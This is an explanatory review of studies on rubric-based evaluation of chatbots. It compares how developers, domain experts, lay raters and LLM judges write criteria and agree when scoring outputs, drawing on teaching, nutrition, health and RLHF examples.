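Szymanski and colleagues followed a team of developers and experts for 12 weeks. The team shared a rubric and debated how closely the developers' scores matched the experts'. The study reports no agreement coefficient, but it usefully traces who wrote the criteria, who ended up applying them, and why the team set some of them aside.

### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

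The team was building a chatbot to advise university instructors on their teaching. The team worked with a private university's teaching centre, whose consultants already gave such advice in person and acted as the project's domain experts. The three developers were a user-experience project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. A scholar from the centre set the project's goals and met with the developers twice a week.

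One of the researchers joined the team between June and August 2025, spent 70.8 hours observing daily meetings, planning sessions and workshops, had access to the team's Slack channels, and interviewed developers and experts near the end. Fieldwork like this is good for establishing the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time, which they tend to tidy up in later interviews. But a study of one team can't show how common a practice is, and without paired scores it can't show whether a shortcut made the evaluation less accurate. The embedded researcher also led the analysis and discussed it with colleagues, but no second person coded the notes independently.

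### A generic draft and light edits

The developers wrote the first rubric themselves, using online guides to good practice in teaching consultation. They soon decided that it was too generic and that they lacked the knowledge to fix it. The project manager informally rated the draft about six out of ten and thought expert help could bring it to nine, which explains why the team organised workshops.

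Two paid experts attended each of the three 90-minute workshops. The developers explained the project and the LLM judge, and the experts edited the draft criteria in a shared document. The experts then compared some of the chatbot's answers with the judge's scores before trying the chatbot themselves.

The experts disagreed with some of the judge's scores and tried to fix the criteria by clarifying the wording, adjusting the scales and adding context. Szymanski and colleagues say these edits stayed minor because nobody could rerun the judge during the session to see what an edit did. Suppose a consultant would give an answer 1 out of 3 for encouraging reflection and the judge gives it 3. The wording might be loose, the scale might lack a description of a 1, or the judge model might be bad at recognising reflection. The way to find out is to change one thing and score the answer again, as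 one expert asked to do.

The task also confused some of the experts. Several kept judging the chatbot when the developers wanted them to judge the criteria. Another said it took time to connect the criteria to their own work and would have liked to see them beforehand. The light edits are therefore poor evidence that the experts endorsed the developers' draft. They may have had larger objections but no practical way to work them out in 90 minutes.

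### Developers score in the experts' place

The team next asked experts to score chatbot conversations, planning to compare their ratings with the judge's. For each conversation, an expert had to read the whole exchange, decide which criteria applied, choose a rating and justify it. This proved too tedious, and the developers took over the scoring.

The developers scored the outputs themselves partly because they were available and partly because they believed the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They had some reason to believe this, since they had listened to six experts discuss the wording, they saw the centre's scholar every week, and the project manager had some training in AI in education. They also wanted to catch obviously wrong answers, which a developer can often do without an expert's help.

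The workshops totaled only four and a half hours, and part of that time went to explaining what an LLM judge was. A developer who hears an expert discuss a criterion learns how the expert interprets it, but doesn't gain the knowledge the expert would use to judge a particular answer. For example, a developer may learn that consultants value questions that make an instructor reflect, but still not notice that the chatbot's question hints at the expected answer. Experts' standards can also shift as they read more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift, so a developer's understanding of those standards may go out of date.

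The team could have tested the belief without taking more of the experts' time. Some experts had rated chatbot responses before the team gave up on expert scoring. The developers could have scored the same responses without seeing those ratings, then compared the two sets of scores. The sample would probably have been too small for a precise kappa, but the comparison could have revealed a large difference in leniency.

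The same uncertainty affected the LLM judge. The developers tried different prompts until its rankings were closer to the manual assessments, which by then came from both experts and developers. If the developers were more lenient than the experts on some criterion, tuning the judge to match them would have made it lenient too, and its agreement with them would then have seemed to confirm their scores. The technical lead also worried that the judge's scores changed when someone added unrelated material to its prompt.

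### When near-perfect scores remove a criterion

The developers met regularly to decide which criteria mattered. They were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, so they looked for criteria on which the two models scored differently. If nearly all the scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead said, "maybe that criterion is not important", and the team tried another.

This tests whether a criterion separates two models. It doesn't test whether two raters agree on it. In an invented example, a developer and a consultant each score 100 conversations from the team's chatbot and 100 from a rival model:

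| Criterion | Developer passes (chatbot / rival) | Consultant passes (chatbot / rival) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a respectful tone | 99 / 98 | 98 / 99 |
| Suggests only strategies that research supports | 100 / 99 | 70 / 85 |
| Prompts the instructor to reflect | 80 / 50 | 60 / 55 |

If the team went by the developer's scores, it would drop the criteria on tone and research and keep the one on reflection. Dropping tone would do little harm to the comparison, because the two raters must have agreed on tone in at least 97 of every 100 conversations, and neither saw a real difference between the models.

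Dropping the research criterion is a serious mistake. The developer gives nearly perfect scores because they can't tell which strategies research supports, while the consultant fails 30 of the chatbot's conversations and thinks the rival is better. The reflection criterion is kept because the developer's scores for the two models differ by 30 points, although the consultant's differ by only 5. The same thing could happen if the near-perfect scores came from an LLM judge.

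The team's rule was reasonable for its immediate purpose, since a criterion that everything passes can't help choose between two models. Kappa would also have been uninformative for such a criterion. But before dropping it, someone has to check whether an expert would give the same high scores. Even if the expert would, a team may want to keep the criterion to catch a later version that fails it.

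### A similar project that published figures

*SIMINSTRUCT* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar chatbot project at the University of Notre Dame. It shares an author with the ethnography, so it is not an independent second case, but it contains some figures and a good example of a failed criterion.

The researchers had found that an LLM judge scored the chatbot's coaching differently than experts did, and they wanted to know whether the rubric or the judge caused the difference. Six experts, working in pairs, revised the rubric in two-hour workshops. They unanimously rejected a criterion that asked whether the coach directly answered the instructor's question, because a good consultant often redirects the question or asks one back. Two developers could have applied that criterion with near-perfect agreement and still marked down good coaching for not answering directly.

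All the groups made similar revisions, which suggests that the experts shared a standard that the original wording didn't express. The experts thought they had improved the rubric, but after several rounds of revision the judge still couldn't apply it as they did. Chen and colleagues decided to use human raters for the final evaluation.

Two people then independently scored 220 conversations on four criteria, each with three levels, without knowing which model had produced them. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.65 for the team's own model and 0.53 for GPT-4o. These figures are hard to use as a benchmark for agreement between developers and experts, because the paper calls the raters "human annotators" and doesn't say whether they were developers or experts. The figures also pool all four criteria, so they could hide poor agreement on one of them. If each rater took the stated five hours,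 they averaged under two minutes per conversation.

The project also shows that a rubric can miss something experts notice straight away. To collect training data, the researchers had experts coach instructors simulated by an LLM. An LLM judge scored these conversations on relevance, depth, context and coverage of teaching concerns, and they averaged 2.80 out of 3. But the experts remarked that the simulated instructors agreed with every suggestion, while real instructors push back. None of the four criteria covered this, so a conversation could get full marks even if the instructor agreed with everything.

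### Who chooses among the experts' requirements

Chiang and colleagues interviewed 10 people, four from industry and six from universities, about how their teams evaluate language models. The interviews add some breadth, but less than might be expected from 10 people, because five of them were expert evaluators on a single teaching chatbot and the paper shares two authors with the ethnography.

The interviewees described clear hierarchies in which experts contributed requirements and developers or project leads decided which to implement. One interviewee, who worked as both a developer and an expert, said colleagues had "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do", and that the result did not capture all of the experts' experience.

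It isn't clear from the remark whether "the LLM" was the system or the judge. If it was the system, choosing criteria it can already meet makes it look better than it is, whereas if it was the judge, choosing criteria it can apply makes the scores more consistent but leaves out whatever it is bad at judging. That probably includes much of what the team needed experts for. In either case, developer and expert could agree perfectly on the remaining criteria because the ones they would have disagreed about were left out.

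Developers who want to implement an expert's requirement still have to work out what it is. One team used a "show-and-tell" method, in which an expert corrected a bad answer and the developers received both versions. Suppose an instructor asks a chatbot how to get a silent class talking. The chatbot lists eight techniques, and the expert replaces them with two techniques and a question about class size. A developer could conclude that answers should be shorter, offer fewer suggestions, or ask about the class first. Each conclusion would lead to a different criterion, and the two answers don't show which one the expert had in mind.

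Some of the experts wanted to work with colleagues, and two asked for time to think on their own first. Experts can work on the wording together and still do an agreement check, as long as they then score a fresh set of outputs separately.

Interviews at other organisations suggest that experts are often more involved than this. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from fields including healthcare, law, education and car design (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Fifteen described expert evaluation as a continuing collaboration, and 13 described workshops or similar sessions for reaching a shared understanding. In one company, interior designers scored the accuracy of the system's outputs on a platform that an intern had built. Only three of the 19 were using LLM judges, though that number is probably out of date.

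Twelve of them began with what they called "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and forms an impression. These impressions can turn into criteria. A researcher on an educational product kept a list of qualities they had liked or disliked in the outputs and gave it to an LLM as evaluation criteria. This is a sensible way to start, but one team member's taste can be in the rubric before a domain expert has seen it.

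People also chose what to measure partly by how useful it was to the team. One data scientist picked measures that they could improve. This and the chatbot team's interest in telling two models apart are both good reasons to choose a measure, but neither ensures that a developer and an expert would score it alike.

Van der Maden and colleagues also report a disagreement between technical staff and users. While testing a car's voice assistant, the team asked people to think aloud. Sometimes the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug because the response didn't match the intended behaviour, but the user was delighted and thought it had done just what they wanted. Someone writing a criterion for that response would have to choose whether to judge it by the intended behaviour or by what the user needed.

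### Naming the cause of a disagreement

Chiang and colleagues define their five types of disagreement, which they adapted from a 2005 theory by Briggs and colleagues, without giving a developer-expert example of each. The examples here are invented, using the teaching chatbot:

| Difference of | What differs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | What the words refer to | For "addresses the instructor's problem", the developer checks the question as asked. The consultant checks the difficulty behind it. |
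| Mental model | How people expect the criterion to work | The consultant adds "where appropriate" and expects the judge to use discretion. The developer expects the judge to apply it erratically. |
| Information | What people know | The chatbot suggests matching lessons to students' "learning styles". The consultant knows that research doesn't support this, and the developer doesn't. |
| Goals | What people want to achieve | The developer wants a usable suggestion in the first reply. The consultant wants instructors to reach their own solution. |
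| Taste | What people prefer when they share a goal | Both want a supportive tone. The developer likes warm praise, and the consultant finds it condescending. |

Chiang and colleagues built MultEval, a tool in which several people can propose and test changes to criteria. It prompts an LLM to suggest the cause of a disagreement by choosing the earliest type in the list that applies. The order makes sense because people who mean different things by "addresses the problem" can't yet tell whether they also want different things.

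People can all understand a criterion and still have different goals. In *TeachingCoach*, another Notre Dame project, Molnar, Li and colleagues (2026) had teaching experts rate conversations from a general-purpose GPT model and from a chatbot trained to coach instructors step by step. On encouraging reflection, the experts gave the coaching chatbot an average of 2.59 out of 3 and the general model 1.68. But when 41 instructors and teaching staff tried the coaching chatbot and a general model, 21 preferred the general model and 13 preferred the chatbot. Many liked getting ideas quickly. However, 18 credited the coaching chatbot with teaching them something, compared with 13 for the general model. A developer who wants quick suggestions and a consultant who wants reflection could therefore each find support among these users. The study reports no agreement statistic for the experts.

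The types also overlap, as with the developer who likes warm praise and the consultant who dislikes it. If the consultant dislikes it because of experience with instructors who stopped listening after being flattered, the two differ in information. They differ in goals if the developer wants praise because it keeps people using the product. An observer who sees only the two scores, or two versions of the criterion, has to guess which kind of difference it is.

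The low agreement between the two researchers who labelled 40 proposed changes to criteria suggests that such guesses are unreliable. The criteria were for a mental health chatbot, and the researchers decided for each type whether it applied. After discussing their differences, they agreed on a set of labels and clarified the definitions, and an LLM then labelled the same proposals using the definitions and worked examples. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

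| Difference of | The two researchers, before discussion | The LLM against the agreed labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Mental model | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Information | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Goals | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Taste | −0.09 | 0.28 |

The researchers' values are all well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Some may be low partly because a type was rare, but even then there is little evidence that the two researchers recognise the same cases.

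Chiang and colleagues regard the LLM's results as a positive validation. They also say that people and the model both had more trouble with the types that need more interpretation, but the figures don't really support this. The LLM did best on information and mental model, where the researchers had barely agreed, and worst on meaning, where they had agreed most. Clearer definitions may explain part of the improvement, since the LLM had them and the researchers at first did not. But the researchers revised those definitions while discussing the same 40 proposals, so the test was easier than it would have been with new proposals.

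A more basic problem with the test is that GPT-5 wrote all 40 proposals, along with the reasons attached to some of them. No two people had disagreed, so there was no real cause to identify. In a working team, a developer could ask the expert why they failed an output, which should make the diagnosis easier. Until someone tests the types on real disagreements, they are best used as a list of questions to ask, and a team shouldn't rewrite a criterion based on a label alone.

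### Four experts and an administrator

Chiang and colleagues also watched four teaching experts use MultEval to write a rubric together. All four had doctorates and at least seven years of professional experience, and they had previously evaluated a teaching chatbot as a team. No developer took part, so the session shows how experts negotiate with one another.

The session lasted only 90 minutes, including an interview. Each expert spent 10 minutes alone drafting criteria from a set of 26 chatbot answers. The experts then had 30 minutes to combine their drafts. They had the tool open, but spent the first 10 of those minutes talking over Zoom, merging duplicates and agreeing on a common vocabulary. One expert thought the group had produced seven criteria where a person working alone would have produced two or three.

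The participants disagreed very little, mostly about matters such as how to name the criteria. They had more trouble deciding how specific to be and whether their phrasing would affect the judge, though one suspected it wouldn't. Unlike the experts in the ethnography, they could change a criterion and rerun the judge, but they ran out of time to do this systematically.

The low level of conflict isn't surprising, since the experts shared a profession and an employer, and nobody had a product to ship. They said they would have argued harder if a criterion had produced unexpected verdicts or contradicted their own experience. Chiang and colleagues treat the session as a best case and expect more tension in mixed teams. That seems right, though they didn't observe a mixed team.

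The main difficulty was over authority. MultEval lets an administrator accept or reject proposals and delete criteria. At first the group didn't want an administrator, and the member they had in mind for the job said they were all equal. Shortly after starting work, they changed their minds and appointed that person. Another member later admitted avoiding the role because they were nervous about not fully understanding the task.

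The group appointed an administrator without settling what that person could decide. Some members expected the administrator to choose which criteria went into the final rubric, which is how the software was designed to work. The administrator saw the job as purely logistical and accepted each proposal without reviewing it, because the group had already removed the duplicates. This caused no trouble among four people who mostly agreed. But if a developer and an expert wanted different criteria, an administrator who accepted everything would leave both versions in the rubric.

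## Studies that give experts and non-experts the same task

There seems to be no published study that has developers and domain experts score the same outputs against the same criteria and reports how often they agree. The teaching-chatbot team came close, because its developers took over scoring from the experts, but Szymanski and colleagues report no paired scores. The closest studies instead compare experts with lay people, researchers with raters they hired, or experts with an LLM judge.

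Lay people are an imperfect stand-in for developers. Neither group has professional knowledge of the subject, but developers have usually read many of the system's outputs and may have discussed the criteria with experts, which should bring their scores closer to an expert's. Developers would also like the system to pass, which could push their scores further away. Comparisons with lay people are therefore better for identifying which criteria cause disagreement than for predicting a developer's kappa with an expert.

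### Lay people and clinically trained raters

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had experts and non-experts score the same chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which people described their problems. The rubric covers nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing comforts the user, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame. In an invented example, a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because the friend no longer cares. The reply "That sounds painful" would count as soothing, and "they clearly don't value you" would count as endorsing. Raters first decided whether each behaviour was present and, if it was, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

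Two raters from a university's counselling programme each scored the same 60 responses. Ninety-four US adults scored those 60 and 30 others, with about three people scoring each response. The lay raters used a reworded rubric, so any difference between the two groups' scores may come partly from the wording.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa, one trained rater against the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
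| Weighted kappa, average lay score against average trained score | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Behaviours present that the lay majority detected | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours absent that the lay majority marked absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The last two rows count only the cases on which both trained raters agreed.

On endorsing, the lay raters' kappa was 0.41, close to the expert baseline of 0.40, but the 0.41 was calculated from averaged scores, which smooth out individual slips, and the 0.40 from the scores of two individuals. Individual lay raters barely agreed with each other on endorsing (an intraclass correlation of 0.08), so a lone developer who scored like a lay person would probably do much worse than 0.41. The baseline is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

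The detection figures are more informative. Both trained raters saw endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters saw it in only 18 of those (60 percent). With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent.

Such errors can be invisible in a system's overall score, so a team that compares only the two groups' pass rates can miss them. Suppose 30 of 100 responses endorse the user's account, and lay raters make mistakes at the measured rates. They would correctly flag 18 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 70. Their total of about 28 flags is close to the correct 30, and McNemar's test would find no difference in leniency because the 12 misses roughly balance the 10 false alarms. Yet the lay raters would miss 40% of the endorsing responses, and more than a third of their flags would be wrong.

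The lay raters were lenient on some criteria and harsh on others. They saw soothing in 41 percent of the cases where both trained raters saw none. If a team counts soothing as a merit and endorsing as a fault, seeing too much soothing and missing endorsing both make the system look better. But the lay raters also missed a third of the reframing, which would make the system look worse. A team that finds its developer lenient on one criterion therefore can't assume the same about the next.

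Chi and colleagues also asked the lay raters how helpful each response was. The chatbot had answered every post with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two LLM judges found that it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend than as a therapist. The lay raters scored the friend's responses 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a negligible difference. When asked directly about endorsement, raters detected some of the difference that their helpfulness scores didn't show, but far from all of it.

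### Breaking a broad question into narrow ones

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Google researchers Metwally and McDuff (2025) replaced 1-to-5 scales with many narrow yes/no criteria for scoring answers about conditions such as diabetes and obesity. The raters included experts, non-experts and an automated rater. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was significantly higher with the yes/no criteria.

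The full list of criteria was too long for people to score, so the researchers kept only those relevant to each answer. At first, three medical experts decided relevance by majority vote, and later the researchers used Google's Gemini model instead. The shorter list kept the gain in agreement and halved scoring time for both experts and non-experts. The halving seems to be relative to the full list in one part of the account and to the 1-to-5 scale in another, but the short list was faster than the scale in either case.

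Higher agreement doesn't by itself show that narrow questions let a non-expert score like an expert. Non-experts can agree more closely with one another without getting any closer to the experts, as when both engineers passed the answer about acetaminophen and the cold remedy. Part of the gain may also be arithmetic, because a score built from dozens of yes/no answers is steadier than one built from a few ratings, just as the average of several raters' scores is steadier than one rater's score.

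In this project, the expertise goes into writing the questions and deciding which ones apply, so the raters need less of it. Gemini matched the medical experts on 77 percent of its decisions about which questions were relevant, and the raters agreed with each other as much as when the experts had decided. Metwally and McDuff conclude that an imperfect filter is good enough. But if the filter wrongly removes the only criterion about drug interactions, the raters will agree just as well on the rest, so their agreement can't show that a question is missing.

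A separate test is better evidence that the yes/no criteria measure real differences in quality. The researchers generated two answers for each of 141 people with metabolic conditions, one using the person's full health data and one leaving out important biomarkers. An automated rater consistently scored the second answer lower with the yes/no criteria, but not with the 1-to-5 scale. The yes/no criteria therefore detected at least one fault that matters. However, the researchers chose that fault themselves, so the test doesn't show how the criteria handle faults nobody anticipated.

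Two other projects found similar gains with different pairs of raters. *RubricsTree* (2026) compares an automated judge with a panel of six clinical experts. The judge reached a kappa of 0.787 with the panel when it used narrow yes/no criteria, compared with 0.431 for a baseline that scored more holistically. A different panel had curated the criteria, so they already contained expert knowledge, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the yes/no format did.

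*Safe RLHF* (2023) compares hired raters with one another as they chose the better of two responses. They agreed 61.65 percent of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. This increase required no added expert knowledge. Raters who weigh helpfulness and safety differently will disagree about which response is better overall even if they agree on how helpful and safe each one is, and splitting the question removes that source of disagreement.

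### What experts write and others leave out

If the expertise is in the narrow questions, it matters who writes them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users and five language models. The dietitians averaged 12 years' experience and the teachers eight. Half the lay users had seen a dietitian or nutritionist, and the other half had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant.

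Each participant worked on three prompts in one subject, such as a request for advice on Crohn's disease or for a hint on an algebra problem. They first read only the prompt and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then read three model outputs and spent about 15 minutes adding or revising criteria. The five models followed the same two steps, with deliberately simple instructions.

The dietitians put numbers and prohibitions into their criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one criterion required any recommended cereal to have less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10 percent for both fibre and protein. Another ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting in weight-loss advice. Lay users asked for what they would want as readers, such as a full list of ingredients or a short introduction before the mathematics. The models' criteria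 mostly restated the prompt, such as one that required "clear, actionable dietary advice" suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

An engineer could apply the dietitian's criterion about cereal without expert knowledge, as with the criterion about the acetaminophen dose, but would need expert knowledge to apply the model's criterion about Crohn's disease. This is a reason for caution when developers do their own scoring with a rubric drafted by a model.

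The researchers sorted the criteria into themes and counted them. These are averages for each source over the three prompts, before and after reading outputs:

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the client follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | none |
| Understandable nutrition advice | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
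| Visual formatting, nutrition | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| Visual formatting, maths | 0, then 1.8 | 1.0, then 1.6 | 0, then 0.8 |

The second number counts criteria that participants added or revised, so a fall doesn't mean that they dropped the earlier ones. The groups are also tiny, so an average of 0.4 across five people is only two criteria. Still, the dietitians wrote criteria about the safety of a diet from the start, while none of the five lay users wrote one, even after reading outputs that recommended diets the dietitians considered harmful. Lay users thought of formatting or readability straight away, but the dietitians wrote nothing about either until they had seen some outputs.

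Experts and models sometimes produced opposing criteria. After the outputs were available, one model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added one that the answer should not mention the glycemic index. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed. An engineer and a dietitian might agree on whether an answer mentions the glycemic index and still reach opposite verdicts on the answer if their rubrics conflicted in this way.

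Nobody in this study scored outputs against the finished criteria, so it contains no agreement figures. But together with the results on endorsement, it suggests that narrow criteria let non-experts apply an expert's knowledge when the expert can replace a judgment with something anyone can look up, count or recognise, and that they work less well when the rater still has to interpret, as in telling comfort from endorsement. They also can't cover a fault that the expert would notice but didn't foresee. For example, one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an output had recommended them.

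A team can easily check whether its rubric is missing a criterion. An expert reads some outputs that passed every narrow criterion and says whether they would give each one to a client. Any output the expert rejects points to a missing criterion, which even perfect agreement on the existing criteria would not reveal.

### Criteria that change while people score

The dietitian showed criteria drift when she added a criterion after seeing the paleo diet recommended. The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which reports a study of nine practitioners using a tool called EvalGen. All nine were developers who had built products on language models, and no domain experts took part.

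EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several automatic checks for each, some in code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks for a simple system that picked out up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

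Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they scored. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two of the five had required everything the system picked out to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

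Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to score outputs but work out their criteria by scoring. Writing criteria means guessing which cases will come up, and the writer may miss some. One participant who had started from EvalGen's suggestions said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Drift can improve a criterion or weaken it. Changing "all proper nouns" to "most" may correct a criterion that was too strict for its purpose, or it may lower the standard to fit what the system could do. Developers have more reason to lower a standard, but experts can do it too. The dietitians and teachers began to ask for bullet points and an encouraging tone after reading outputs that had them, and Szymanski and colleagues wonder whether this was drift or overfitting to the examples. A change that would make the system's current outputs pass should probably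 have a justification that doesn't refer to those outputs.

Drift also complicates the measurement of agreement. Suppose a developer and an expert end up with the same standard, but the developer reached it only after scoring 40 of 100 outputs. If the developer would now score 10 of those 40 differently, raw agreement is 90 percent instead of 100, and the team may blame the developer's lack of expertise. Rescoring the early outputs would fix this, but some people resist changing their scores. One EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. This is another reason to measure agreement on a fresh set of outputs.

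The developers in this study also disagreed with one another about what a criterion meant. All of them had some version of a rule against hashtags. For a tweet containing #Nike, one developer thought the system shouldn't extract Nike at all, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so matched only the second developer's marks. Neither needed special knowledge to score tweets, so some of the disagreement between a developer and an expert will also come from reading a criterion differently. A team can estimate how much by also having two developers score the same outputs.

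### Researchers and the raters they hired

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the best of several outputs, and a model learns to produce what they prefer. Developers usually hire non-expert raters to make these choices, and several early papers report how often the two groups agreed. These papers measured agreement on overall preferences, not on separate rubric criteria. The roles also differ from those in an application team, because the developers set the standard and the raters had to learn it.

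In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters choosing among four outputs agreed with an author 44 percent of the time on one task and 38 percent on the other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters choosing between two summaries agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers choosing between two assistant responses agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 percent of the time.

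A random choice among four outputs matches another person's 25 percent of the time, and a random choice between two matches 50 percent of the time, so the raw figures aren't comparable. The last column corrects for this in the same way as kappa, using those two figures as chance agreement:

| Task | Pair | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four outputs, sentiment (2019) | Researcher and hired rater | 44% | 0.25 |
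| Four outputs, summaries (2019) | Researcher and hired rater | 38% | 0.17 |
| Four outputs (2019) | Two researchers | 60% | 0.47 |
| Two summaries (2020) | Researcher and hired rater | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two assistant responses (2022) | Researcher and hired rater | 63% | 0.26 |

Pairs of researchers did about equally well in 2019 and 2020. The hired raters were far behind the researchers in 2019 but had caught up by 2020, when their four-point lead was within the margin of error.

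The 2020 researchers scored a small set of summaries themselves to find confusing points before writing the instructions. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, compared raters' choices with their own, and dismissed the lowest performers. To detect what they called labeler drift, they repeatedly included the same kind of comparison and found that preferences mostly didn't shift. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing and conversations, and checked agreement only afterwards.

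Training probably helped narrow the gap, but the tasks and models also changed, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Within the 2020 project, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best raters on the easiest ones. The published rates exclude comparisons on which either person had no preference.

For application teams, the 2020 results make it plausible only that a developer could learn to apply an expert's standard when both can see the relevant facts. Someone can learn in a few weeks what a researcher wants from a summary of a Reddit post, because they can already read the post and see what the summary leaves out. A developer can't acquire a pharmacist's knowledge from good instructions and office hours.

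Selecting raters who agree with the researchers can also inflate agreement rates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that its raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. According to the RLHF survey, they had passed a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. Similarly, a team that picks the expert who agrees most with its developers would raise its developer-expert agreement without improving the rubric.

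Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without a real opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A rubric gives raters more definite questions, but a developer who has no basis for judging whether a diet is safe still has to choose yes or no, unless the rubric allows "cannot assess".

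### LLM judges as the other rater

People who build an LLM judge often check it against their own verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two authors scored 664 rubric items and matched the judge on 89.3 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.76. This is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria as its builders do, but not that it applies them as experts would, unless the builders are experts themselves.

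Experts and LLM judges have agreed less well on overall preferences. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to questions in dietetics or clinical psychology, with 25 questions in each field. When told to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68 percent of the time and with the psychologists 64 percent. Without that instruction, agreement was four points lower in each field. Dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time, and psychologists 72 percent.

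The researchers then gave lay people the same task, and they agreed with the ordinary judge 80 percent of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that the model had learned lay preferences in training. If so, a judge that agrees with a team's developers may reflect non-experts' preferences. But we can't tell from these figures how often lay people and experts agreed with each other. If a judge matches lay people on 80 percent of choices and dietitians on 64 percent, the two groups could agree on anywhere from 44 to 84 percent.

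GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer results look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Raw agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent in the 13 studies compared on that measure, with a median of 83 percent. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the 10 studies compared on it, with a median of 0.78. Better models are probably part of the reason, but many of these judges checked facts or assigned labels instead of choosing the better answer. Agreement was 89 percent for checking facts in hospital summaries and 73 percent for rating mental health counselling.

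The choice of reference can affect measured agreement more than the choice of judge. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. When two experts split on a yes/no criterion, either verdict agrees with at least one of them.

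## How far experts agree with one another

A team can't fairly ask a developer to agree with experts more closely than experts agree with one another. None of the studies that measured agreement among experts included developers, but several had experts score the same outputs separately, and one has tens of thousands of paired verdicts.

### Pairs of physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench uses an LLM judge to score models' answers. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians score answers against 34 general "consensus criteria", which cover matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing context. Each verdict was "met" or "not met".

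*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer scored against one criterion, and 94.1 percent of cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians. The physicians gave a pass 77.0 percent of the time and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

If two physicians each passed 77 percent of answers at random, they would agree about 65 percent of the time. They agreed about 78 percent of the time, for a kappa of a little under 0.4. That figure probably overstates their agreement, because it pools all 34 criteria. The engineer and the physician in the invented 100-output example had a kappa of 0.40, so by this measure the engineer would match a physician about as well as another physician does.

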